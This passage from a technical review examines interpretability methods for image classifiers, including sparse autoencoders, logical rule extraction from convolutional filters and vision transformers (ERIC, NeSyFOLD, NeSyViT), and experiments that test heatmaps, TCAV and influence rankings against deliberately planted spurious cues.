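If concepts are spread over several filters, it may help to look for directions, that is, for particular mixtures of filter responses. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns such directions from data, without any labels. Let $x$ be the list of responses that an image produces in one layer. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, often more of them than there are filters, and describes $x$ as a sum $\sum_i z_i d_i$ in which few of the numbers $z_i$ differ from zero. Each direction with its number is called a feature. A common version of training minimises

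$$\Big\|x-\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $x$, and the second makes every active feature costly.

In a layer with two filters, beds might activate the first, pelicans the second, and snow both equally. Neither filter would stand for one concept, but a dictionary with three directions of length 1 could separate the concepts: (1, 0) for beds, (0, 1) for pelicans and (0.71, 0.71) for snow. If an image gives the responses (1, 1), the coefficients add up to 1 + 1 = 2 for "bed plus pelican" but only 1.41 for "snow" alone. The autoencoder penalizes larger sums, so it represents the image as snow. It would do the same with a photograph of a pelican on a bed. The method works to the extent that such combinations are rare.

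In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) adapted ResNet-18, a convolutional network, to ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, then applied a sparse autoencoder to its activations just before the final layer. Each class had one dominant feature. In one picture of a golf ball, weaker features picked out the texture of the ball and parts of the golf club. An expert would want to know about an accompanying cue like the club.

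To test whether the network used a feature, Flovik weakened the final layer's weights:

$$w'_{ij}=w_{ij}\cdot\max(0,\;1-\alpha|c_j|)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the share of the feature's direction that falls on input $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Suppressing the main "church" feature brought accuracy on churches close to zero and hardly affected the other classes. This shows that the network depends on the feature. But a feature that is active for one whole class gives little more information than the label, so the result does not show whether the network recognises churches by their steeples or by the sky behind them.

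Another feature responded to towers and was active for churches and for old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, barely changed accuracy on churches and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Flovik concludes that the network had learned a spurious negative link between towers and chain saws. However, the formula weakens every input to the tower feature, and other features use the same inputs, so the change for chain saws may have come from one of those other features.

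Flovik found similar results in a vision transformer, a newer kind of network without convolutional filters. On a dataset with a hundred classes, more of the features were active for several classes, and suppressing one had larger side effects. These tests measure how features relate to classes but, unlike Network Dissection, do not count how many features match a single concept.

Stability is a more serious problem. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) explains that small changes in the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size or the random starting weights can produce very different features that rebuild the responses about equally well. The loss therefore gives no basis for choosing one dictionary over another. Automatic interpretability scores are not a reliable basis either, since random dictionaries can score about as well as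 learned ones. An expert who objected to a rule about feature 12 might find that no such feature exists after the next run, even though the classifier has not changed. Filters, by contrast, stay the same unless someone retrains the network.

Rocchi and colleagues propose to check a dictionary against concepts that people have labelled. They take the directions from a concept bottleneck model, which has to predict labelled concepts first and may use only those predictions to choose the class. For each labelled concept with direction $v$, they ask whether a few of the autoencoder's features add up to it:

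$$v\approx\sum_i \alpha_i d_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0$$

Reconstructing a concept's direction from features means little unless it takes only a few of them. In the example with two filters, a dictionary containing only beds and pelicans would still rebuild the direction for snow, as 0.71 times each. Rocchi and colleagues therefore use several measures together, including how many features the reconstruction needs and whether those features are active in the same images as the concept. Agreement was highest at an intermediate level of sparsity. The check covers only labelled concepts, so it cannot confirm that a feature for an unlabelled cue, such as a scanner's border or a photographer's tag, is more than an accident of one run.

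## Extracting logical rules from a trained network

Filters make convenient predicates because they are stable, even if doubts remain about what each one detects. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi used them this way in *ERIC* ("Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions", 2020), and Padalkar and colleagues extended the approach in *NeSyFOLD*. Both methods run the training images through a trained network, reduce each filter's response to "active" or "inactive", learn rules that predict the class from these values, and name the filters that appear in the rules.

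### Turning feature maps into ones and zeros

A feature map contains many numbers, but a predicate needs a single true-or-false value. Both methods first condense the map into a norm, which measures its overall size. ERIC adds up the absolute values (the l1 norm), while NeSyFOLD takes the square root of the sum of the squares (the l2 norm). Compare two small maps:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

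A and B both have an l1 norm of 4, but A has an l2 norm of 4 and B has an l2 norm of 2. NeSyFOLD therefore gives a higher value to a strong response in one place than to a weak response spread across the image. Neither norm records where the response occurred, so no rule can distinguish a bed in the middle of the room from a bed seen through a doorway on the left.

Binarisation then compares the norm with a threshold for that filter. ERIC uses the filter's mean norm over the training images. NeSyFOLD combines the mean $\bar a_k$ with the standard deviation $s_k$:

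$$\theta_k = 0.6\,\bar a_k + 0.7\,s_k$$

If a filter has a mean norm of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, NeSyFOLD's threshold is 6 + 2.8 = 8.8 and ERIC's is 10. A response of 9 therefore counts as active only for NeSyFOLD (leaving aside that the two methods measure the norm differently). NeSyFOLD's threshold can be the higher one for a filter that responds weakly to most images and strongly to a few. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 8, it is 11.6, while ERIC's is still 10.

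The result is a table with a row for each image and a column for each filter, so the last convolutional layer of VGG16 gives 512 columns. Responses of 12 and 40 both become a 1, so the rules cannot use the difference between them, although the network's later layers can.

### ERIC's rules for road scenes

ERIC learns its rules with a decision tree. The tree splits the training images by whether one filter is active, using the filter that best separates the classes, and then splits each group again in the same way. Every path from the top of the tree to an end becomes a rule. Townsend and colleagues allowed at most five levels of splitting in their main results and stopped earlier if a branch would hold less than 1% of the images in the branch above it.

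They trained VGG16 networks to distinguish three kinds of road scene, using all ten combinations of three from five classes. The rules were on average about 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks on test images, but the gap ranged from 0.1 to 21.3 points. Each rule-set used between 33 and 56 different conditions, so ERIC at least narrowed down which of the 512 filters were worth inspecting. ERIC can also link filters across several layers, but accuracy fell with each added layer and the number of conditions grew exponentially.

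Townsend and colleagues named each filter by looking at the ten training images with the highest norms and writing down what they had in common. One filter responded to crowds, another to cliffs or mountains, and another to tree tops. Others were harder to name. They called one "grey" and another, whose top images included cars, a lake and some planks of wood, "TreesMisc". They suggest that such a filter may have picked up a regularity that people have not noticed and have no word for.

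The rules were most accurate for desert roads, forest roads and streets. One rule classifies a scene as a street if it contains a crowd and no grass. This works well because the network only had to tell streets from two kinds of road where crowds are rare. People would not reason this way, since crowds gather in many places without grass. Townsend and colleagues also show a forest scene with people and no grass that both the network and the rules classified as a street. This is one of three hand-picked examples of shared errors, so it illustrates the rule's faithfulness to the network but cannot be used to measure it.

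The rule depends on which classes the collection contains and will fail on a group of hikers. That is a more useful reason for an expert to reject it than its strange appearance, since a more natural-looking rule, such as "grass but no trees, therefore desert road", can have the same weakness. In another example, both that rule and the network misclassified a forest road with grass at its edge and only a few trees.

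### Default rules and their exceptions

NeSyFOLD replaces the decision tree with FOLD-SE-M, the multi-class version of the algorithm that Wang and Gupta (2022) describe in *FOLD-SE*. FOLD-SE-M learns default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. The standard example is "Birds fly, unless they are penguins."

Suppose the training data contain two ordinary birds that fly, and a penguin and a cat that do not. The algorithm starts with a rule that has no conditions, so it classifies everything as flying. It then adds the condition that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones, here "is a bird". The rule now covers both flying birds but wrongly covers the penguin too. A setting called the ratio determines how many such mistakes are acceptable. At a ratio of 0.5, one mistake for two correct cases is just within the limit, so the algorithm stops adding conditions and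 looks for an exception. It swaps the examples, making the penguin positive and the two flying birds negative, and the same procedure finds the condition "is a penguin". Exceptions can have further exceptions, learned by swapping again.

A second setting, the tail, discards any rule that covers too few training examples. Wang and Gupta introduced it because an earlier version of the algorithm produced many rules of little use. On census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, that version learned nine rules. Two of them covered 5,427 test cases, and the other seven covered three in total. With the tail setting and a new way of choosing conditions, the algorithm learned only two rules for this task and was just as accurate.

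Each row of NeSyFOLD's table represents an image, and each filter is a possible condition in a rule. The rules form an ordered list, and the first rule whose conditions hold determines the class. Rules near the top generally cover the most images.

### Reading a prediction, and reading the whole rule-set

A program called s(CASP) can trace how the rules reached a particular answer. In a 2023 workshop version of the work, Padalkar and colleagues give an example from a network trained on desert roads, driveways and forest roads. The first rule classifies an image as a forest road if the filter named trees2 is active, house4 is inactive and an exception does not apply. The exception applies if a filter for houses and buildings is active while trees3 is inactive. In the trace for one photograph, the image is a forest road because trees2 is active, there is no evidence for house4, and there is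 no evidence for the exception, because trees3 is active. "No evidence" means only that a filter's response did not exceed its threshold, so there may still be a house in the picture.

Understanding the rule-set as a whole is harder, even when it is short. The one for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens has nine rules, including three exceptions, and was right on 80% of test images. Its first rule says "kitchen" if cabinet1 is active, unless one of these holds:

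- cabinet4 and cabinet8 are both inactive;
- bed1 is active and cabinet2 is inactive;
- a filter for countertops, toilets and sinks is active, and cabinet5 and cabinet6 are both inactive.

Padalkar and colleagues summarise this as a room with cabinets, no bed, and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink. But the rule allows bed1 to be active in a kitchen as long as cabinet2 is active too. Whether that makes sense depends on how cabinet2 differs from the other cabinet filters. Eight of the 13 predicates in this rule-set are called "cabinet", and we can't tell from the names how they differ.

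The order of the rules can also mislead. In the rule-set for roads, the second rule assigns every remaining image with an active house5-building2 filter to "driveway". The fifth rule assigns "driveway" if house5-building2 and road2 are both inactive, and the sixth assigns "forest road" if road2 is inactive. By the fifth rule, house5-building2 is inactive in every remaining image, so the fifth rule takes all those with road2 inactive and the sixth never applies. The paper nevertheless interprets the sixth rule as covering unusual forest roads, so an expert could object to a rule that has no effect.

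### How the predicates get their names

NeSyFOLD names filters automatically, using photographs in which people have outlined and labelled every object. For each filter in the rules, it selects the ten photographs with the highest norms, enlarges the feature map to the size of the photograph, and uses it as a mask that leaves only the responding region visible. Every concept $c$ then gets a score for each masked photograph $\hat\imath$:

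$$\text{score}_c=\frac{\text{number of pixels in } c\cap\hat\imath}{\text{number of pixels in }\hat\imath}$$

The method adds up each concept's scores over the ten photographs and rescales the totals to sum to 1. It then names the filter after the highest-scoring concept and any others within a chosen margin of it. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets1_door1". The numbers in the name distinguish the filter from others with the same label.

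Padalkar and colleagues call the score an intersection over union, but they divide only by the masked area, so the score does not fall when much of a concept lies outside the mask. Suppose the mask covers 1,000 pixels, 600 of wall and 400 of bed, in a photograph with 20,000 pixels of wall and 450 of bed. The formula gives 0.6 for "wall" and 0.4 for "bed", so the filter is labelled "wall". Dividing by the union, as Bau and colleagues did in Network Dissection, gives 0.03 for "wall" and 0.38 for "bed". The mask covers nearly all of the bed and a tiny part of the wall, which suggests that the filter responds to the bed and that its coarse map extends past the bed's edges. Dividing by the masked area may therefore favour large things such as walls, floors and sky, which fill much of any mask wherever it falls.

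As in Network Dissection, the names come from a fixed vocabulary. A filter that detects something outside the vocabulary is named after whatever labelled thing occupies the same part of the image. If a photographer's tag always appeared at the bottom of bedroom pictures, the tag filter would probably be called "floor", and the rule "floor, therefore bedroom" would seem reasonable, though a person looking at the ten photographs might notice the tag. When Townsend and colleagues were still naming filters by hand, they noted that automatic methods would be limited by their dependence on finite lists of labels supplied by people. The researchers had no outlined images for traffic signs and handwritten digits, so they did not label those rules.

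Padalkar and colleagues tested whether filters detect the concepts they are named after. For each test image that the rules classified correctly, they identified the rule that decided the classification and the filters active in it. A person then checked the masked image, and a filter passed if the image showed at least one concept in its name. The pass rate rose as the margin grew, but so did the number of concepts in each name, which made the test easier to pass. For example, a filter named "wall, floor and bed" would pass for almost any patch of a bedroom.

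This test also did not cover inactive predicates. Many rules include a condition such as "no grass", which is meaningful only if the grass filter reliably becomes active when grass is present. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single filter for dogs missed the dog in many pictures, which is a reason to doubt that filters are this reliable.

An experiment in the workshop paper comes closer to testing whether the filters' names describe concepts. The researchers trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, then wrote a rule by hand that classifies any scene with sand and water as a beach, a class the network had never seen. The rule recognised 690 of 1,000 beach photographs. This suggests that the two filters respond to something like sand and water outside the training classes. However, the researchers applied the rule only to beaches, so the result does not show how many lakes or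 deserts it would misclassify as beaches.

### How closely the rules follow the network

Fidelity is high for two kinds of room and falls quickly as more are added. The table shows the results of Padalkar and colleagues, averaged over five runs. Size is the total number of conditions in all the rules, counting repeated uses of the same filter. The 28 conditions for two kinds of room involve 16 different predicates, and the 131 for ten kinds involve 84. The last two columns come from networks retrained with Elite BackProp.

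| Classes | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Size | Fidelity, Elite BackProp | Size, Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% | 93% | 28 | 93% | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 84% | 85% | 49 | 87% | 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 64% | 67% | 131 | 70% | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 42% | 46% | 131 | 49% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 | 85% | 99 |

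ERIC did somewhat worse on the same classes, with a fidelity of 89% and a size of 52 for two rooms, and a fidelity of 39% and a size of 208 for ten. ERIC's code is proprietary, so these figures come from its publications, and the two methods differ in the networks they used as well as in how they learn rules, because the networks were trained separately.

The result for ten rooms depends on learning the rules only from the 10% of images in each class to which the network assigned the highest probability. Without this selection, average fidelity was 23%, and the algorithm found no rules in two of the five runs. The average appears to include the failed runs as zeros, so fidelity in the other three was probably about 38%.

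Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to binarisation, because more classes require more filters and each filter loses information when its response becomes a 1 or a 0. The form of the rules may also contribute. According to *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), a single rule made of conditions joined by "and" usually describes a unit in a network poorly, because many different combinations of inputs can activate the unit. If any two of bed, pillow, lamp and curtain are enough for "bedroom", six ordinary rules are needed, one for each pair. The paper proposes M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N conditions do, so one rule can cover all six pairs. Training an ordinary classifier on NeSyFOLD's table of ones and zeros would show how much of the decline comes from binarisation and how much from the rules, but *NeSyFOLD* does not report this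 test.

Elite BackProp, by Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), reduces the loss by changing the network. It adds a penalty during training that strengthens the few filters most likely to be active for each class and suppresses the rest. Padalkar and colleagues retrained each network this way for 50 more passes through the images, with five favoured filters per class, or 20 for the ten rooms and the traffic signs. The average rule-set size over all the datasets fell from 120 to 36, while fidelity rose slightly. The filters also matched their names better, and each name contained fewer concepts. However, the rules describe the retrained network, not the original. A hospital examining a classifier already in use would get rules for a different one, which might rely on different cues.

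Researchers report the size of a rule-set as a measure of readability. Padalkar and colleagues justify this with human evaluations by Lage and colleagues (2019), who found that people have more difficulty interpreting larger rule-sets. This is a good reason to prefer 12 conditions to 52, all else being equal. But the count doesn't reflect the order of the rules, although each rule after the first depends on all those above it having failed. Nor does it reflect any difference in clarity between "bathtub1" and "cabinet8". Leaving out cues that the network uses, because they are rare or usually accompany a cue already in the rules, also shortens a rule-set.

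### From the rules to the network's reasons

Padalkar and colleagues hope that experts will find biases by reading the rules, and expect the strongest biases to appear near the top, where rules cover many images. This requires the rules to reflect the features the network uses as well as its outputs, which high fidelity does not guarantee. Suppose the network in the cows and camels example classifies entirely by background, while the rule-set mentions only the animal's shape. Shape and background conflict in 14% of the images, so the rules match the network's output on the other 86%. That is slightly higher than NeSyFOLD's fidelity for three kinds of room, even though the rules misidentify what the network uses.

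Such a mismatch is possible even though the predicates come from inside the network, because the later layers may give a filter almost no weight. When ERIC and NeSyFOLD use only the last convolutional layer, they skip those later layers and learn a new mapping from filters to classes. Sawant and Krejčí caution that extracted rules often explain an approximation of a model's decision boundary (where it switches from one class to another) rather than the computation the model performs. Ablating the filters named in a rule would test more directly whether the network relies on them.

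Low fidelity is a more obvious problem. For ten rooms, the rules and the network give different answers on more than half of the images, so the rules cannot explain those answers. Even a fidelity of 93% leaves 7% of the images unexplained, and those may be the ones that matter. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the images. A rule set could differ from the network on all of them and still have a fidelity of nearly 99%.

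ERIC fits its rules to the network's outputs, not the true labels. If a network classifies waterbirds in a forest as landbirds, ERIC also treats them as landbirds, and its rules may therefore include the background. An algorithm fitted to the true labels might instead pick a filter for bills or webbed feet that doesn't affect the network's classification. The rules would then correct the network's mistake instead of revealing it. *NeSyFOLD* does not specify whether it uses outputs or true labels. The choice could matter more for a weaker network, but it makes little difference when a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, as in Townsend and colleagues' experiments, where training accuracy was between 95.0% and 99.6%.

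Learning only from confident images also leaves the algorithm with no information about which filter the network relies on when shape and background conflict. A network that uses both is most confident when they agree, so the top tenth of the cow photographs would all show cow-shaped animals on grass. Both filters are active in those images, so a rule needs only one of them.

The minimum-coverage setting can exclude a rare cue from the rules. For the labelled rules in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Padalkar and Gupta set this minimum at 0.5% or 1% of the training images. For five kinds of room with 4,000 training images each, 1% is 200 images. If a photographer's tag appeared in 150 of them, no rule or exception could depend on its presence, because both have to meet the minimum. Yang and colleagues found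 that a network can learn a spurious pattern from as few as one to three images, so the network may well use a cue that these rules cannot contain. Lowering the minimum would allow rules that use such a cue, but also many rules that reflect accidents of the training set.

### Grouping similar filters

The same paper by Padalkar and Gupta offers a way to shorten the rules without retraining the network. Since several filters often respond to one concept, it lets each predicate stand for a group. For each filter, the method takes the ten images with the highest norms and compares the filter's feature maps with those of every other filter, using cosine similarity:

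$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the two maps written out as lists of numbers. Maps of (3, 4, 0, 0) and (4, 3, 0, 0) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while maps that respond in entirely different places have a similarity of 0. The method adds filters to the group if their average similarity exceeds 0.8. It then averages the norms within each group and binarises the average as before.

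Grouping reduced the size from 28 to 11 for two rooms, from 49 to 31 for three and from 131 to 83 for five, with equal or slightly higher fidelity. When confident images were not selected, fidelity for ten rooms rose from 23% to 33%, but one run in five still produced no rules. Elite BackProp shortens the rules more for three and five rooms, but with grouping the rules still describe the original network.

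Grouping filters by cosine similarity can make spurious cues harder to find, because it measures whether two filters respond in the same place, even if they respond to different things. A filter for a horse's legs and one for the hurdle in front of them could end up in the same group, although a horse expert would want to separate them.

### Rules from a vision transformer

Padalkar and Gupta (2025) extended the approach to vision transformers in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, here 16 by 16 pixels, instead of using filters, and repeatedly updates the description of each patch using information from all the others. It also collects information from the whole image in a separate list of numbers, which a final layer turns into class scores.

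Their method, NeSyViT, removes this final layer and puts 128 new units in its place, each with an output between 0 and 1. Training then pursues three goals. A contrastive loss makes the outputs similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. A sparsity loss keeps most outputs near 0. The third is an entropy loss, which pushes every output $z$ away from the middle by penalising

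$$-z\ln z-(1-z)\ln(1-z)$$

The binary entropy of an output is 0.69 nats at 0.5 but only 0.20 at 0.95. After training, outputs above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, which loses little information because most are already close to 0 or 1. FOLD-SE-M learns the rules from these binary values.

Over seven datasets, the rules were 98.0% accurate on average, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary vision transformer. Padalkar and Gupta report this as a gain of 5.14%, meaning percentage points. Half of the gain comes from the dataset of ten kinds of room, where accuracy rose from 76% to 94%. Without that dataset, the average gain is 3 points, and on traffic signs the rules were one point worse. The comparison also does not show that rules are better than an ordinary final layer, because the two networks had different training objectives and the contrastive loss may account for the gain. Testing the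 retrained network with an ordinary final layer would help to settle this.

NeSyViT abandons the original aim of explaining an existing classifier. The modified network has no final layer, so it makes no class predictions for the rules to match. The paper therefore reports accuracy but not fidelity, and the rules must have been fitted to the true labels. Because the rules themselves make the decision, there is no hidden final layer that they might fail to match. It is still uncertain what in the image makes each of the 128 units active.

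The short rules help little with that. The network that classifies two kinds of room has two rules with one condition each, and the one that classifies 43 traffic signs has 43 rules with 51 conditions in total. Training encourages each unit to respond mainly to one class, so a rule such as "if unit 106 is active, the image is a bedroom" may add little information beyond the label, as with Flovik's church feature.

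Judging by the images that activate it most strongly, unit 106 does seem to detect beds, but Padalkar and Gupta found that two other units in the same rule-set responded to mixtures of features. They acknowledge that the automatic names, which come from NeSyFOLD's labelling method, are less reliable for transformers. In the rules for ten rooms, an active "floor" unit indicates a kitchen, and one "bed" unit indicates a home office if no earlier rule applies. An expert might take these for spurious cues when only the labels are wrong, and would have to check the images that activate each unit to find out.

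## Experiments with planted cues: heatmaps, concept scores and their readers

To check whether an explanation is right, researchers need to know what the classifier relies on, and nobody knows that for certain about a classifier in ordinary use. Researchers therefore build classifiers with a known fault. They add a cue to the training images of one class, train a network, and confirm that adding the cue to new images changes the network's answers. They then test whether an explanation reveals the cue. Some compare the explanation with an ideal one. Others show it to people, because a highlighted cue helps only if somebody notices it and realises that it should not matter.

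### The husky and the wolf

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). To test whether people would spot a bad classifier, the researchers hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They trained a linear classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers planted this fault deliberately, but later papers sometimes cite the experiment as a case of an explanation uncovering a network's reliance on snow.

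The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier labeled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with explanations and answered again. The explanations came from LIME, a method that hides random parts of a photograph, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The parts with the largest weights form the explanation.

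| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation, and the two mistakes among the ten photographs gave them a strong hint. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change may have come from a second look or from hearing the same questions again.

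In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the task with comparison groups and a stricter test. Each of 242 online participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without seeing any heatmaps. They repeated this process until they had done it three times. The classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so knowing what a wolf looks like did not help. Participants who saw no heatmaps while studying predicted about 62% of the answers correctly. Those who studied with Grad-CAM heatmaps, which highlight where the feature maps of a late layer raise the class score, reached 82%. Participants reached 75% with heatmaps made by covering parts of the image, as Zeiler and Fergus did, and 66% with the plain gradient maps that Simonyan and colleagues introduced. The result for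 gradient maps was not significantly better than for no explanation. A control group that saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier scored 59%, so extra pictures alone do not explain the gain.

The same researchers also ran a task with two kinds of fox that an ImageNet classifier often confuses, and none of the six heatmap methods helped. They suggest that a heatmap shows people where to look but not what matters there. Across their three tasks, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, although the tasks also differed in many other ways. Snow is an easy cue by this standard because it lies outside the animal and looks like nothing else in the picture.

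### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case where the person reading the explanation does not know what the cue might be. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of growth, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment they marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They describe the blur as a non-visible cue.

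They classed a network as faulty if its spurious score, the share of images whose predicted class changes to the cue's class when the cue is added, was above 0.85, and as sound if the score was below 0.1. These cut-offs separate the two groups clearly but leave out networks that rely partly on a cue. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 network may have been one of these, since swapping the markers changed its output strongly without always changing the diagnosis.

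The team then used a structural similarity index to compare heatmaps. The index matches two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ideal heatmap for a faulty network highlights only the cue. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image, integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals while passing back through the network.

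| Heatmaps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against sound network, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty against sound network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

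The top row covers a known cue. Someone who checks a tagged X-ray for the tag will usually see it highlighted. For the blur, the corresponding values on hand X-rays were only 0.13 to 0.21.

The second row measures false alarms. Heatmaps of sound networks also resembled the ideal map for a faulty one, even though adding the tag hardly ever changed these networks' answers. On the dog photographs, heatmaps of the faulty and sound networks were almost impossible to tell apart. The plain gradient scored 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the sound one. Some of this similarity may come from the large dark areas that any two sparse heatmaps share, but a person who sees a bright tag in a heatmap still cannot conclude that the network uses it.

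The bottom row simulates a user who does not know about the tag and opens only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps would not alert this user. Their evidence is less direct than this conclusion suggests. Values of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the maps of the two networks did differ. However, a real user has only one network and no sound one to compare it with, and an odd patch of heat over the wrist does not suggest a tag in the corner. Two sound networks trained from different starting weights might also produce maps that differ this much.

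Guided backpropagation scored highest in every row, including those where a high score is bad. Earlier research cited in the paper found that maps of this type hardly depend on the weights in a network's upper layers, which would make the maps look alike for any two networks. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on editing chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, raises a similar objection to heatmaps in general, that some barely change when researchers replace a network's weights with random ones.

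### Testing a concept by name

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from a concept that the user names, not from a heatmap. Their method is called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures and runs both through the network. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their responses in one layer. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector $v$. For each zebra photograph $x$, the method calculates how the zebra score $h$ would change if the layer's responses $f(x)$ moved slightly in that direction:

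$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

In a layer with two filters, suppose $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1). Then $S$ is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. Unlike a heatmap, it summarises a whole class in one number, but it ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the zebra score only slightly in every photograph still has a TCAV score of 1.

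Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and keep the concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tests TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written at the bottom. Four networks were trained on sets that varied in how often the word matched the picture. They were then tested on photographs without captions, where a network that had relied on the caption should do badly. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV scored the picture above the caption. For cucumbers, the networks relied less on the caption and more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV scores shifted in the same direction.

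Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps from two of these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They ranked picture and caption correctly 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The caption was visible and the question named it, so the workers knew to consider it. But they had to judge which of two highlighted things mattered more, which is harder than noticing one. No group of people read TCAV scores, so the experiment compares people's judgments from heatmaps to a calculation.

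Adebayo and colleagues tried TCAV on their own faulty networks. For the hand X-rays, the anatomical concepts were the finger joints, wrist and forearm bones, which radiologists inspect to judge growth. A radiologist marked these regions in the images. When the team tested only these concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of faulty and sound networks. When they also tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores showed that the network relied on them. TCAV did not detect reliance on the blur, even when they tested for it. It gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did, but its user has to think of testing for a cue such as the tag.

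Methods that discover concepts automatically could remove that requirement. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the cutting step isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images they examined and did not work for stripes or blur.

### Ranking the training images

A further type of explanation points to training images instead of pixels or concepts. It ranks them by how much each one influences the network's answer for a given test image. The influence of a training image $x_i$ on the loss $\ell$ for a test image $x_t$ is

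$$I(x_t,x_i)=-\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

The two gradients describe how the loss on each image changes with the weights $\theta$, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. With a single weight, gradients of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 6, the influence is −1, so counting the training image more heavily would lower the loss on the test image. The formula can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues trained a simpler linear model to imitate the network and applied the formula to that model. The outputs of the two models had a correlation of 0.87.

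If a faulty network receives a tagged X-ray, the most influential training images should carry tags too, and the share of tagged images near the top of the ranking did rise. To find the fault, the user still has to choose a tagged X-ray as the test image and notice what the top images have in common. Otherwise the ranking can be misleadingly reassuring. People often judge its quality by how many top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image. Planting a cue raised that share because every tagged training image came from one class, so the faulty network looked better than the sound one.

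### Two hundred readers, told and not told

Adebayo and colleagues also gave the explanations to 200 people, of whom 30 were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers using heatmaps (SmoothGrad), TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the classifier's predictions. The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk where the paper reports statistical significance.

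| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

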